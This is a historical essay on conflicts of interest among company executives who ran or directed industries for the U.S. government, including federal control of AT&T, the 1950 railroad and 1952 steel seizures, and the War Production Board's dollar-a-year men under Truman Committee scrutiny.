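Several states went to court to stop the new rates, which let AT&T charge more. AT&T lent the Post Office its general solicitor, who prepared the government's defence, while Guernsey directed the cases from the background. The Supreme Court upheld the rates on June 2, 1919, in a case from South Dakota.

The increases may still have been justified, and someone with no stake in AT&T might have recommended the same ones. Wages and materials had become more expensive, and in the year of federal control the Bell System earned $53.3 million towards the $66.4 million that the government owed it. Congress had appropriated nothing for running the wires, and Burleson wanted them to cover their own costs. He blamed the shortfall on the lawsuits, which had kept many of the new rates from taking effect until control was nearly over.

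Burleson's own staff for the wires consisted mainly of three economists and statisticians, a consulting engineer and a few auditors. The administration cost the government $176,387, for an industry that took in $493 million during the year. Burleson was proud of the low overhead, but with so few staff he relied on the companies to tell him what they needed. In February 1919 H. B. Thayer of AT&T passed on Washington gossip to Vail that one member of the Wire Control Board had gone back to his old job, another avoided telephone business when he could, and the third had a desk piled with unread papers. Thayer's account is second-hand and comes from a company man, though the FCC also describes the board as overburdened.

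### Suppliers, mergers and the return of the wires

Bethell's everyday decisions also favoured existing arrangements. The day after the board took over, he told the Bell companies to buy as far as possible from their usual suppliers, the main one being Western Electric, which AT&T controlled. Burleson had earlier asked an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, and the president of another telephone company to negotiate mergers between telephone companies serving the same towns. Burleson kept final approval, but the smaller firms still had to bargain with an officer of their largest competitor. Thayer's memorandum reports that John Koons, a member of the Wire Control Board, was hearing complaints from across the country that the Bell System had absorbed the independent companies.

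The independent telephone companies also had a man in this position. The operating board hired F. B. MacKinnon, vice-president of their national association, at $5,000 a year to deal with the companies on its behalf. He kept his post at the association and worked from its offices.

Burleson wanted the government to keep the wires. He told a House committee in July 1918 that, if the Post Office ran them well, they would probably never go back to private owners. His letter to the President, *AS Burleson to Woodrow Wilson*, enclosed a paper giving reasons for government ownership. The executives running the system for him had different plans. In May 1919 Vail began a campaign to get the lines back, and after the Supreme Court's decision he pressed for a bill that would return them and keep Burleson's rates for a year. On June 6 Vail and MacKinnon jointly telegraphed every state commission. Congress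 returned the wires on August 1 and kept the rates for four months, unless state authorities changed them sooner.

AT&T's books showed that the government still owed the Bell System $13.4 million. The company dropped some disputed items, gave up a further $1.25 million to avoid a long audit, and settled for $9.3 million. The FCC blamed the deficit on the contract and the form of organization. It saw no evidence of government inefficiency, since the same people had run the system before, during and after federal control. This conclusion seems fair, although it leaves out how much rising costs would have hurt any operator.

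One company president, Clarence Mackay, did lose his place. He controlled Postal Telegraph, Western Union's chief rival, and was among the most open opponents of federal control. Burleson awarded Mackay's companies $1.68 million a year. Mackay claimed everything their land lines had earned, about $3.8 million, and the government sued him for the difference. In 1919 Burleson removed Mackay's management from the company. This showed that a Postmaster General could dismiss an executive who resisted him, but Mackay's conflict of interest was no worse than Bethell's. Mackay pressed his company's claims against Burleson in public, while Bethell could pursue AT&T's from inside the administration. Postal Telegraph also had to take orders from an operating board that had a representative from Western Union but none from Mackay's company.

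### Railroad presidents in uniform

The railroad seizures of the 1940s had a narrower purpose, to prevent strikes. President Roosevelt took possession of the lines on December 27, 1943, three days before the unions planned to stop work (Roosevelt, 1943). TIME's *LABOR* (1944) describes a major and a lieutenant colonel bringing a mimeographed copy of the order to the Union Pacific's headquarters in Omaha. In 1946 President Truman put a civilian agency, the Office of Defense Transportation, in charge of the seized railroads (Truman Library, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*). In 1948 he put the Army in charge again (Truman, 1948).

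The railroad seizure of August 1950 is the best documented. Two unions had called a national strike for 6 a.m. on August 28, during the Korean War. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1950), Truman called seizure "imperative for the protection of our citizens". The government took possession of the railroads fourteen hours before the strike was due to begin.

Executive Order 10155, reprinted in the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1950), put the railroads under the Secretary of the Army. He could act through any "public or private instrumentalities or persons" he chose and delegate as much of his authority as he thought necessary. He had to leave the companies' managers in their jobs "to the maximum degree possible". The companies could keep paying dividends unless he directed otherwise. The order did not require anyone who exercised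 the Army's authority to resign from a railroad, sell shares or stay out of decisions affecting his own line.

The Secretary passed the work to an assistant secretary, Karl Bendetsen, who had never run a railroad. Bendetsen divided the country into seven regions. According to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Dispute Between the Railway Carriers and Four Operating Brotherhoods* (1951), all seven regional directors were leading railroad executives whom the Army had recalled to duty as Reserve officers. The committee identifies six as the presidents of the Southern, the Norfolk & Western, the Baltimore & Ohio, the New York Central, the Rock Island and the Northern Pacific. A vice-president of the Pennsylvania, also a Reserve brigadier general, assisted the chief of operations.

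The Army made at least one railroad president a colonel. A newspaper photograph published as *Same Job, Different Clothes* shows John Farrington of the Rock Island in a colonel's uniform. According to the caption, he had to wear it "to keep control of his Rock Island railroad" and take control of twenty others. The other regional directors may have been colonels too, but the Senate committee does not give their ranks.

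The executive order listed twenty railroads in the central western region, including the Santa Fe, the Burlington, the Union Pacific and the Southern Pacific. Farrington now supervised several of his own company's competitors, as A. H. Smith of the New York Central had in 1918. But McAdoo had set out to run the railroads as one system, and Smith could divert freight from one company's tracks to another's. The Army mostly wanted each company to keep carrying its usual traffic, so Farrington had less opportunity to help the Rock Island.

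The owners also kept their usual financial stake in the railroads. Bendetsen told the committee that he hoped to end the seizure with an exchange of releases, as the government had done before. Each railroad would give up its claims for the taking, and the government would give up any claim to the profits. The companies would keep any profits and bear any losses, so a president who ran his line profitably for the Army was earning money for his own stockholders.

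### The unions' objection

The committee found that the trains ran smoothly and that the public noticed no change. It approved of commissioning railroad officials, because the Army had too few experienced people of its own. But it criticized the Army for seeking no advice from the unions and giving their members no place in the organization. The railroads were in a dispute with their workers, and the executives on one side of it now also held the government's authority.

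The unions themselves had asked Truman to seize the railroads three weeks before he did so. The yardmen wanted a 40-hour week at the pay they had been getting for 48 hours, a raise of about 31 cents an hour. In December 1950 their leaders signed a tentative settlement that would have given them 25 cents more an hour by January but delayed the shorter week for at least a year. The unions rejected it, and yardmen across the country began to report sick. On February 8, 1951, the Army ordered everyone back to work within 48 hours. Anyone who stayed out without proof that he was unfit to work would lose his job and his seniority. The same order raised the yardmen's pay by 12 cents an hour, less than half the raise in the rejected settlement.

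Most of the men returned to work. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare reported that, to the workers, the order looked like an employer, backed by the government's power, imposing its own terms during a dispute. The committee added that the law would have condemned an employer who did this in another industry. The committee did not establish that the railroad executives had drafted the order, and the Army may have had its own reasons for wanting the trains moving in wartime. But the presidents' companies stood to gain from a smaller raise, and the workers could not know whose interests the Army's advisers had in mind.

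The committee's majority was sympathetic to the unions. Three of the committee's Republicans, Robert Taft, Alexander Smith and Richard Nixon, accused the majority of lacking objectivity and of meddling in an ongoing dispute, but they did not contest its account of who had run the regions.

### The steel presidents and their lawsuit

In April 1952 the steelworkers' union was about to strike for higher wages. The companies said they could not raise wages without raising prices by more than the government would allow. On April 8, hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills.

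According to Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer immediately called on the presidents of the seized steel companies to serve as operating managers for the United States and to follow his regulations and directions. The government had used company executives in the same way in its wartime coal seizures. The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer, arguing that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the President power to take the mills. The president of Youngstown Sheet & Tube therefore answered both to his company, which was a plaintiff, and to Sawyer, the defendant.

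The presidents openly sided with their companies. Clarence Randall of Inland Steel, by then one of Sawyer's operating managers, answered Truman on national radio and television the following evening. He said that the President had no legal right to the mills and had seized them to repay a political debt to the union. Randall's position was absurd in principle, but it did little practical harm while the government wanted only to keep the furnaces lit, which he wanted too. Everyone could also discount what he said because he said it publicly, whereas Burleson's critics could not discount advice that Bethell gave in private.

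Wages would have been a harder test. Truman's order let Sawyer set the terms of employment in the mills. If he had granted the union a raise, the presidents would have had to pay, on the government's orders and out of their companies' revenues, the wages they had refused as employers. Sawyer had not done so when the Supreme Court agreed in May to hear the case and barred him from changing the terms until it ruled, unless the companies and the union consented. On June 2 the Court ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful, and the steelworkers went on strike.

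### When continuity matters more than loyalty

There is a good case for leaving the presidents in charge. A government that seizes an industry to stop a strike may have only hours to act, and it expects to return the property once the two sides agree. The company's president already knows how to run the firm, and the staff are used to his orders. Making him resign would disrupt the service the government is trying to protect. He also has little conflict of interest, because his stockholders and the public both want the trains to run. An outsider with no railroad shares would be more loyal to the government but could easily do a worse job.

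This arrangement works only while the government and the company want the same thing. Railroad owners and the Army agreed about moving freight, but the unions had little reason to expect the owners to be neutral about pay. Burleson wanted to do much more than stop a strike. He had promised wider telephone service at the lowest cost to the public, and he hoped to bring the wires into the Post Office permanently. AT&T's officers could run the telephones very well for him, but they were poor judges of how much AT&T should charge or whether it should get its property back.

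The defence also assumes that the seizure will be short and that its purpose will stay the same. The government seized the railroads in August 1950 and returned them to their owners two years later, according to a historical note from the White House. Truman's order initially kept the existing terms of employment in force, but less than six months later the Army was setting wages. By then it had built its whole organization around railroad executives. To replace them, it would have needed seven people who could each run a region and did not work for a railroad.

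## Dollar-a-year men in the war production agencies, 1940–1945

During the Second World War the government directed most of American manufacturing without taking possession of it. A refrigerator company kept its plants, its president and its profits, but officials in Washington could cut off its steel or forbid it to make refrigerators. Many of these officials were executives on loan from manufacturers. Unlike the president of a seized steel mill, who mostly ran his own firm for the government, a dollar-a-year man in a production agency could give orders to a whole industry, including his employer's competitors.

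### Priorities, materials and civilian output

President Roosevelt set up the Office of Production Management (OPM) on January 7, 1941. It was the central agency for defense production for the next year, according to the foreword to its published council minutes. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, ran it jointly with Sidney Hillman, a union leader.

OPM's main power was over priorities. At first it could only require manufacturers to fill Army and Navy orders before private ones. A law of May 31, 1941 extended the power to subcontracts, orders for friendly countries, and orders for such things as housing near defense plants. It also allowed the government to allocate scarce materials among civilian uses. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the war administration, gives the example of choosing between juke boxes and cooking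 utensils when aluminum was short.

The War Production Board replaced OPM in January 1942. Roosevelt gave all its powers to its chairman, Donald Nelson, who had come to Washington from Sears, Roebuck. The other members only advised him. *Defensive War*, another part of the Bureau's history, describes eight kinds of control the Board came to use. About 400 materials orders kept scarce materials out of particular products, such as chrome out of car trim. About 350 limitation orders restricted or stopped the production of whole articles except for military contracts. The Board issued most orders of both kinds in 1942. It could also budget the country's entire supply of copper, rearrange a single factory's deliveries, or order a firm to hand over particular goods regardless of its other commitments.

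Branches that each dealt with one industry or material did much of the daily work. A manufacturer who needed motors, valves or lumber sent in an application saying how he would use them. The branches and the priorities staff gave each application a high rating, a low rating or none. In June 1942 as many as 130,000 applications arrived in a week. A reorganization that July made the branches the main centres of control over their industries, although a Requirements Committee still decided how much of each material went to each broad use.

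An executive in one of these branches could help his company by delaying approval of a rival's valves. He could also learn about competitors from the reports that some 30,000 plants in the metal industries had to file from the summer of 1942. These listed each plant's products, stocks of critical materials and unfilled orders, which would have been valuable information for a sales manager.

Decisions also affected company profits more immediately than they had on the railroads in 1918, because the Board did not guarantee manufacturers' incomes. A company that got more copper could usually make and sell more, and its stockholders kept the after-tax profit.

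### Leave with pay

The 1917 ban on outside pay should have made it difficult for a company to keep paying an executive who took a federal job. Attorney General Jackson's 1940 opinion on professors' leave pay, reprinted by Open Casebook, offered a way around the ban. Jackson drew on his department's earlier view that employers could keep paying men called into the armed forces. Congress had since expressly allowed such payments in the draft law of September 1940.

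Jackson wrote about universities and did not discuss companies that sold to the government. The comparison with soldiers is weak for an executive on leave from such a company, because as a branch chief he can decide whether it gets steel. An infantryman whose old employer still pays his salary can do very little for the firm from a training camp.

The War Production Board distinguished dollar-a-year men from men serving without compensation (WOC). James McAleer's study in the Board's historical series, *Dollar-a-year and without compensation personnel policies of War Production Board*, covers the rules for both. The difference hardly matters for conflicts of interest, since neither group could live on its federal pay. *Time* described the dollar-a-year men of early 1942 as "still drawing industry's thousands".

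A. O. Pierrot left the Foreign Service to represent American aircraft manufacturers in South America, among them Curtiss-Wright, Glenn L. Martin and Fairchild. These companies gave him indefinite leave to join OPM, according to *Discussion of Truman Committee Report*, a defence of the Board's Aircraft Branch against criticism printed in April 1942. At OPM he became the contact officer for Latin American aviation, so he handled the same region for the government as he had for the companies, and he could expect to go back to selling their aircraft there. The document does not mention who paid him during his leave.

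Charles E. Wilson gave up more, resigning as president of General Electric to join the Board later in 1942 after both Nelson and Roosevelt had pressed him. He remarked in Time's *Out of the Top Drawer* that he had spent 40 years reaching the presidency and 40 seconds giving it up. Gerard Swope, his predecessor, came back to fill the post until Wilson returned to it in 1944. Wilson's resignation ended his duties to the company while he served, but with an older man filling in, anyone at the Board who dealt with General Electric could have guessed that he would want the job back.

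### Nelson's two rules

On January 28, 1942, two weeks after taking charge of the Board, Nelson told a Senate committee that he could not organize war production without the dollar-a-year men, whom the committee had just criticized. He also announced that no man from industry would make a decision involving his own company, and that no head of an industry branch would come directly from that industry.

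The first rule was a form of recusal. It worked best on the daily applications, which named a company and could be passed to a colleague, and was much harder to apply to an order covering an entire industry. An order limiting the use of copper in radios, for example, affects every radio manufacturer, including the one whose vice-president is drafting it. If Nelson meant the rule to cover such orders, nobody from the radio industry could help write them; otherwise, the rule did not apply to many of the Board's most valuable decisions.

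Nelson's second rule dealt with this problem by putting the executive in charge of an industry in which his company had less at stake. The executive could keep his place at the company. McAdoo had done almost the reverse in 1918, when he usually chose a railroad's federal manager from its own officers and then made him resign from the company.

*Defensive War* credits the policy with preventing each industry from running its own affairs in its own interest, but adds that many branches were run by men who knew little about the industries they directed. This was a considerable drawback, because the government had borrowed these executives for their knowledge of their trades. A carpet manufacturer in charge of refrigerators would have to ask someone which plants could make machine-gun parts, and the best-informed person in the office might well be from the refrigerator industry. Nelson's rule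 allowed that person on the staff because it applied only to branch heads.

In the spring of 1942, people from the aircraft industry still held most of the senior posts in the Aircraft Branch. *Discussion of Truman Committee Report* lists sixteen leading officials and presents as a strength that thirteen had direct experience in the industry, averaging seventeen years. Six of the sixteen had ties to one manufacturer, Curtiss-Wright. The assistant chief, T. P. Wright, had been a vice-president there before he came to Washington in June 1940. According to the biographies in the document, four others had worked for Curtiss-Wright or an earlier Curtiss company, and Pierrot had represented Curtiss-Wright abroad.

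The document does not give the terms on which these men served, so they may not have been dollar-a-year men. Some had left private business long before. Their backgrounds are better evidence of habits of thought and old friendships than of pay. The Board had a reason to advertise them, because senators had complained that it had not one first-rate aircraft production man. A rule that kept industry men out would have made this complaint harder to answer.

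Nelson did not apply the second rule strictly for long. *Out of the Top Drawer* reports the appointment of Hiland Batcheller, a steel company president, to run the Iron and Steel Branch at about the time Wilson joined the Board. The magazine introduced him as "Mr. Alloy". By then, steel was too important for Nelson to leave to someone who would have to learn the business first.

### Keeping contracts with the Army and Navy

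Nelson's most effective safeguard was probably his decision to leave military buying with the Army, the Navy and the other purchasing agencies, although Roosevelt's order allowed the Board to take it over. He did so partly because a change would have slowed production. He also told the Senate committee that he could not have recruited the men he wanted if they had held the contracting power "without having subjected themselves to great criticism".

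A steel executive at the Board could influence who got steel, but an Army or Navy officer signed the contract for shells. This separation was a better protection than disclosure because the executive did not decide who got the contract. The Lever Act of 1917 had applied the same idea on a smaller scale by forbidding an interested adviser to solicit an order from a purchasing officer.

The separation was incomplete, however. Nelson encouraged the Board's ablest buyers to transfer to the military purchasing offices, and the services recruited other businessmen of their own. The Aircraft Branch also advised the services on orders. It claimed to have urged them "time and time again" to place orders with certain companies before production fell behind, but the services usually lacked the funds to do so. *Discussion of Truman Committee Report* does not name the companies. If any of them employed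 the man who recommended it, he was doing much the same thing the Lever Act had prohibited, though his advice may have been excellent and the branch could foresee shortages that a purchasing officer could not.

### Deciding when to stop making refrigerators

Suppose a vice-president of a refrigerator company joins the Office of Production Management (OPM) in the autumn of 1941. His company gives him leave and continues to pay him. He heads the office that deals with household appliances and must recommend when the industry should stop making refrigerators and convert its plants to war work.

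His company makes 40,000 of the 200,000 refrigerators that the industry produces each month, and earns $10 on each. If he delays the order by a month, his company earns another $400,000 and its competitors earn another $1.6 million between them. The delay does not favour his employer over its competitors, and every manufacturer will be grateful and consider him reasonable. The loss falls on whoever needed the steel and copper, perhaps a shipyard that does not know who he is.

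He may also have to choose how to reduce production before it stops. Suppose he cuts every company to half its previous output. If his company made 30,000 refrigerators a month in 1940 and 40,000 in 1941, its monthly quota would be 15,000 based on 1940 or 20,000 based on 1941. A rival that has been losing customers would prefer the earlier year. Both years are defensible, and no one could tell from the order why he had picked one.

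Some of a dollar-a-year man's reasons for delaying conversion could be sound. A refrigerator plant without a war contract, or without the right machine tools, would stand idle and its workers would leave. *Defensive War* describes how the rush to convert in 1942 sent locomotive plants into tank production when the country needed locomotives more. It also found that converting some truck plants to aircraft caused a shortage of trucks later. An official who warned against such mistakes would have sounded much like one protecting his company's sales.

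Under Nelson's rules of January 1942, this vice-president could no longer head the appliance branch. He might run another branch, or stay in appliances as a specialist and argue to a new chief that the industry needed more time. The new chief would not profit from refrigerators, but he would struggle to judge whether the specialist was right.

Having someone outside the branch study the same question was a better check. The Board had a Planning Committee of officials without operating duties, and an Office of Civilian Supply under Leon Henderson, who was also the price administrator. Despite its name, this office pressed for faster conversion, and *Defensive War* considers it the Board's most effective internal critic of special interests. Neither body had to keep a particular industry's goodwill. In the spring of 1942, after an official named Robert Guthrie resigned over the slow pace of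 conversion in several consumer industries, the Board circulated a Planning Committee report that largely agreed with him on policy. Limitation orders followed quickly, and by April 21 Nelson expected to complete the conversion program by the end of May.

### Committees, appeals and lawyers

The Board was stricter with its outside advisers than the Council of National Defense had been in 1917. It eventually had more than 750 industry advisory committees and tried to include firms of every size on them. Members paid their own expenses and received no confidential information. Paid employees of trade associations could not serve. These precautions also protected the companies from antitrust suits they would otherwise have risked by meeting with competitors to discuss output.

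A copper producer on a committee could only give advice, while an executive on leave from the same company could work in the branch and read the applications. The committees' ban on confidential information did little to protect a small competitor if a larger company already had an executive in the branch.

The Office of Defense Transportation also worked openly through the railroads' own organizations, as the Petroleum Administration for War did through those of the oil companies.

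A manufacturer who thought a Board order had treated him unfairly could go to its Appeals Division under Arthur Holcombe. The division took testimony from businessmen, union leaders and the Board's own technicians, and it could relieve a company of an order that caused it exceptional hardship. Nelson made it a policy never to overrule its decisions. A small radio manufacturer could therefore get a hearing from someone other than the branch chief who had cut off his copper. The division could not help the shipyard in the refrigerator example, because a month's delay in issuing an order was not a ruling that anyone could appeal.

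The War Production Board's general counsel, John Lord O'Brian, had insisted from the start that only he could appoint the Board's lawyers. A branch staffed largely by men from the steel industry therefore could not bring in the steel companies' attorneys to interpret the branch's powers.

Union officials could have been another check, since their members had no stake in a company's share of the peacetime market. Nelson attached labor advisers to the industry branches, but the Board never settled whether they were there to represent unions or to work for the government. Nobody seems to have worried as much about whom the businessmen represented. According to *Defensive War*, union leaders also found it harder than company executives to leave their jobs and serve full-time, and most of the Board's staff did not much want to work with them.

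### Evidence of favouritism

The charge that businessmen protected their industries predates the Board. In 1941 OPM, which had filled most of its key posts with businessmen, quarrelled with Henderson's price and civilian supply agency, staffed mainly by civil servants and academics. Henderson's staff accused OPM of underestimating military needs and of hesitating to build new plants because they might leave industry with too much capacity after the war. *Rounding Out Defense Organization* concludes that there was "some truth in these charges".

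It also reports that OPM's leaders were well ahead of the Army and Navy in estimating how much the country would need. Some of their subordinates doubted that the country needed to prepare at all, but so did much of the public before Pearl Harbor. The episode is better evidence of a shared outlook than of men working for their employers, since an aluminum executive who feared empty factories after the war could argue against building them without being told to by his company.

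The Board's own record suggests the same. *Defensive War* describes Nelson as always ahead of his industry branches in pushing the metal industries to convert. The branches may have been slow because their officials had ties to those industries, or because they understood the practical difficulties better than he did. The Bureau of the Budget had helped design the production agencies and preferred stronger central planning, so its historians had some reason to be hard on the branches.

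Neither of these histories tests statistically whether companies with men in Washington did better than those without. Both rely on particular disputes and the judgement of people close to them. Contract totals alone would not settle the matter. In the first six months of 1942 the purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion in contracts, and too many went to the largest corporations while small plants stood partly unused. Large corporations could more easily lend an executive and keep paying him, but they would have won many of the contracts anyway, because they had the engineers and the floor space, and their representatives in Washington could visit the Board whether or not a colleague worked there.

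A convincing study would compare similar companies in the same industry, before and after one of them sent a man to the Board. It would also need to cover materials and priority ratings, which the Board controlled, as well as contracts, which it had left to the services. Even that comparison would miss the refrigerator case, because when a whole industry gains an extra month of civilian sales, the company with a man in Washington does no better than its competitors.

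## The Truman Committee's criticism and the agency's reply, 1942

Nobody in Washington had time for such a comparison in 1942. The senators who criticized the dollar-a-year men that January based their argument mostly on the men's position. They thought an executive on loan from a large company would favour companies like his own, even if he was completely honest, because he would keep thinking as he always had.

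Harry Truman of Missouri proposed the investigation in a Senate speech on February 10, 1941. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*, he had once owned a small business and warned against contracts that made "the big men bigger" while small firms starved. The Senate voted unanimously for a special committee on March 1 and gave it $15,000. The Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII* lists five Democrats and two Republicans as its first members. Three more senators joined in October. The members met in Truman's office to settle their differences point by point, and the committee approved all 51 of its reports unanimously over seven years.

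The committee had no power to give orders. TIME counted twelve investigators and eighteen clerks and stenographers on its staff in March 1943, and thought its influence came from directing public opinion at the people who did have power. It had earned its reputation by investigating army camps. At Indiantown Gap in Pennsylvania, the senators could see that construction had cost more than ten times the original estimate of $125,000. An Army general, Brehon Somervell, credited the camp investigation with saving $250 million. The dollar-a-year men were harder to investigate because the senators had no similar estimate of what an unbiased official would have decided.

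### The report of January 15, 1942

The committee published its first annual report, part 5 of Senate Report 480, less than six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Glotzer's *The Truman and Vinson Reports* (1942) and Howe's *What the Truman Report Revealed And What Should Be Done About It* (1942), both written for Trotskyist papers, include long extracts from its passages on the dollar-a-year men. Both writers thought the senators were much too mild. Their comments are evidence only of how the far left received the report, but the extracts preserve the committee's own wording.

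The committee first thought that companies that lent executives to OPM and kept paying them "obtain other and less tangible, but perhaps even more important benefits" than money. These men had to approve all important procurement contracts, so "contracts must conform to their theories of business". Since the men came from the largest companies, the whole defense program needed those companies' approval.

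This charge is subtler than the charge of steering orders to one's employer. Suppose a steel executive at OPM reviews a plan to split an order for gun mounts among ten machine shops. His own company does not make gun mounts, so it has nothing to gain from the order. But he has always believed that small shops deliver late, so he sends the plan back and suggests one large manufacturer. A rule barring him from decisions about his own company would not have stopped him.

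The committee thought it "only natural" for such men to believe that small and medium-sized companies should not receive prime contracts (those made directly with the government), to feel too rushed to look for small suppliers, and to see no reason to make a large company subcontract work that it could do profitably itself.

The men also would not expect producers of strategic materials to expand, even at government expense, if the new capacity might hurt the producers' profits after the war. They would not expect a large company to convert a plant that was earning good money from civilian goods, and would prefer the government to pay for an additional plant that the company could run on its own terms. An official who thought this way could delay the war program without favouring any particular firm.

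The committee also considered what the dollar-a-year men would do after the war. They were dealing with the welfare of "the class of clients by whom they were formerly employed", and they naturally expected the same class to employ them again. A man from one copper company might never go back to it, but he would probably go back to the copper industry, where a reputation for having been hard on producers would not help him.

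### What the figures prove

The committee complained that nineteen aircraft manufacturers had received most of the orders and government loans, while some sixty others could get no substantial contracts. It had good reason to ask about this concentration, but the figures did not prove that anyone at OPM had caused it. An air force that wants bombers within a year will go first to companies that have already built them, whoever is advising it. To prove favouritism, the committee would have needed to identify a capable small manufacturer that lost an order, an official with a stake in the outcome, and some sign that the stake affected the decision.

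The committee's profit figures have a similar weakness. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors together earned $430.6 million in the first nine months of 1941, against $408.2 million in 1940 and $296.1 million in 1939. The committee used these figures to answer manufacturers who claimed that taxes left no real profit in defense work. According to Howe's summary, the committee also found that the industry had refused to convert because civilian cars were so profitable. The figures establish a motive for delay, but they do not show whether officials on loan from industry helped the companies act on it.

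The committee found that producers of copper, lead and zinc had held back increases in output to get higher prices. The government then signed contracts that, by Glotzer's account, raised the price of copper by 42 percent and of zinc by 33 percent. A company that controls a scarce metal can get such terms without a sympathetic official in Washington, though an official who had spent his career believing the old price was too low could have made it easier. The price increase alone is not enough to tell whether such an official helped.

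Glotzer also reports that the committee blamed "big business minds" in the War and Navy Departments for helping the large companies. If the committee was right, this complicates its case against the dollar-a-year men. Career officers did not draw salaries from steel companies, and few had jobs there to return to, so if they too preferred large contractors, company pay cannot have been the only cause. They may have picked up the habits of the businessmen around them, or found one large contract quicker to supervise than fifty small ones.

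### Bias without dishonesty

The report's most original claim is that the executives "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions which they formerly reached" as managers of large companies. The committee said this would happen on questions of competition from government, taxes, how quickly a company could write off the cost of a new plant, who should pay for the plant, and how much profit a war contract should allow.

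An official could be wrong about profit margins in this way without intending to cheat. Suppose that companies in his trade have normally earned 10 percent on their sales, and that he spent twenty years defending that margin to customers. A manufacturer now asks the government for 10 percent on a contract for shell casings. The official finds this fair, as he would have before the war. But the 10 percent used to cover the risk of unsold stock and the cost of the company's own machinery, and now the government has promised to take every casing and has paid for the machines. Someone from outside the trade might ask why the margin had not fallen. The official does not ask, because he thinks of 10 percent as what the work costs, and he would think so even if he had sold his shares.

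The argument is hard to refute, though, so readers should treat it with caution. Almost any decision that helped large companies could count as evidence of unconscious bias, even a correct one. An official who said that a small shop could not make aircraft engines might have been repeating a prejudice, or he might have based his statement on a visit to the shop. The argument also applies to people outside industry. Truman had owned a small business, and by his committee's reasoning, that experience would still have influenced his views in the Senate.

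The better test for this kind of bias is to ask people with different backgrounds the same question and compare their answers. If engineers without ties to the trade also found the small shop unsuitable, the official's background would hardly matter, but if they disagreed, his superiors would know to review the decision. Although the committee's theory does not prove that any particular decision was wrong, it gives a reason not to leave such decisions only to people with the same background.

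### A recommendation narrower than the argument

The report recommended that the government pay these men itself and that they cut their financial ties to their companies. This was close to McAdoo's rule for railroad managers in 1918.

Howe and Glotzer both saw that the remedy did not address the diagnosed problem. If the men were reflecting opinions they had formed years earlier, a new paymaster would not change those opinions, and if they expected to return to the same class of employers, resigning from one of them would not change that expectation. Glotzer added that the men were "the companies themselves", not merely their representatives.

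They were right about habits of thought, but they went too far in concluding that severance would change nothing. An executive on paid leave knows who will employ him after the war. One who has resigned may end up at his old company or at its main rival, so he has less reason to favour either. He also depends more on his government job, because he has no company job to return to if his chief dismisses him. Severance therefore gives a manufacturer reasonable protection against favouritism toward a rival, but it does much less for a shipyard that needs steel an entire consumer industry would like to keep.

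Big business called the report one-sided and accused the senators of playing politics, according to Glotzer, while newspapers objected that it generalized and should have named individuals. The newspapers' objection was reasonable, because an honest branch chief could not clear himself of a charge that the committee had made against everyone in his position. But naming individuals would have suggested misconduct, and the committee was arguing that harm could occur without any.

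OPM, the agency the report criticized, was already being replaced when the report appeared. Roosevelt had announced Nelson's appointment two days earlier, on January 13. TIME later credited the committee with forcing the President to set up the War Production Board, and the Senate Historical Office also thinks its findings spurred the change. The committee could have had this influence before the report appeared, since it had been holding hearings and issuing criticism for months. Nelson had to answer a recommendation based on OPM's record.

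### Nelson's defence

Nelson appeared before the committee on January 28. According to the caption of a news photograph, the Harry S. Truman Library & Museum's *Donald M. Nelson and Senator Harry S. Truman* (1942), he told the senators that they were hampering him by scaring off businessmen the war effort badly needed, and that he had to have dollar-a-year men because their knowledge of business was essential.

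The agency needed people who knew the factories. Victory (1942), the official weekly bulletin of the emergency agencies, reported that Roosevelt wanted 60,000 airplanes, 45,000 tanks and 20,000 antiaircraft guns that year. A study Nelson released showed that the country could build them only if many plants switched from peacetime goods to weapons, and he set aside the next six months, until about August, for the changeover. Planners had to know which presses in a typewriter factory could stamp gun parts, how long the retooling would take, and whether a foreman who said it was impossible was telling the truth. The people who knew these things worked for the manufacturers, and civil servants had little time to learn them.

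Nelson's second point was that he could not expect such men to exchange their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000 a year, a view Glotzer reports with scorn. That was a good salary in 1942, and most Americans would have had little sympathy. An executive with a $40,000 income, a mortgage and two children at college could perhaps have managed on a quarter of his pay for a few months. But if he had to resign, he would also have given up his seniority and possibly his pension for a job that would end with the war. A rule requiring resignation would have favoured men with private fortunes, who often owned the most stock.

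The Truman Committee in effect proposed McAdoo's severance rule without the high federal salaries that had made it workable. Paying a thousand executives $40,000 each would have cost the government $40 million a year, a tiny fraction of what it was spending on war contracts. The obstacle was political, and letting the companies pay the executives avoided it. Otherwise, Congress would have had to approve salaries four times those of the senior officials working alongside them, in a year when it was drafting young men into the Army.

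The claim that the criticism frightened off recruits is the weakest of the three, at least as far as anyone can test it. Men who turned down jobs in Washington rarely gave a senator's speech as their reason, and they may have wanted to stay at home anyway. Charles E. Wilson came later that year despite the criticism and the loss of his post at General Electric, but a plant manager who had less money and whom the President had not personally asked might well have declined to avoid appearing in a committee report.

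TIME welcomed the exchange as a hopeful sign, because quarrels at OPM had gone on in the corridors and settled nothing. This one settled that Nelson would decide. He kept the dollar-a-year men and let them keep their company salaries, and the committee could only keep watching them.

By calling the men's outlook natural and subconscious in its report, the committee gave up any general charge that they were corrupt. Nelson could then defend their patriotism, which the committee had not attacked, without answering its argument about how they thought.

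Yet Nelson's rule against choosing a branch head from the industry he would control came closer to meeting that argument than the committee's own proposal did. The rule did nothing about pay, but it called for a chief with no settled opinions about the trade and no old job waiting for him there. Such a chief might still believe that only large companies were reliable, because he could have learned that in any industry, and neither the rule nor the committee's recommendation did much to counter that belief.

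Nelson left the buying to the Army and Navy, but this did not keep the dollar-a-year men away from all contracts, because the Board had a Contract Review Branch. According to the catalogue entry for the Senate Special Committee Investigating National Defense Program's *National defense. Investigation of national defense program, hearings* (1942), the committee covered that branch and the dollar-a-year men in the same volume of hearings.

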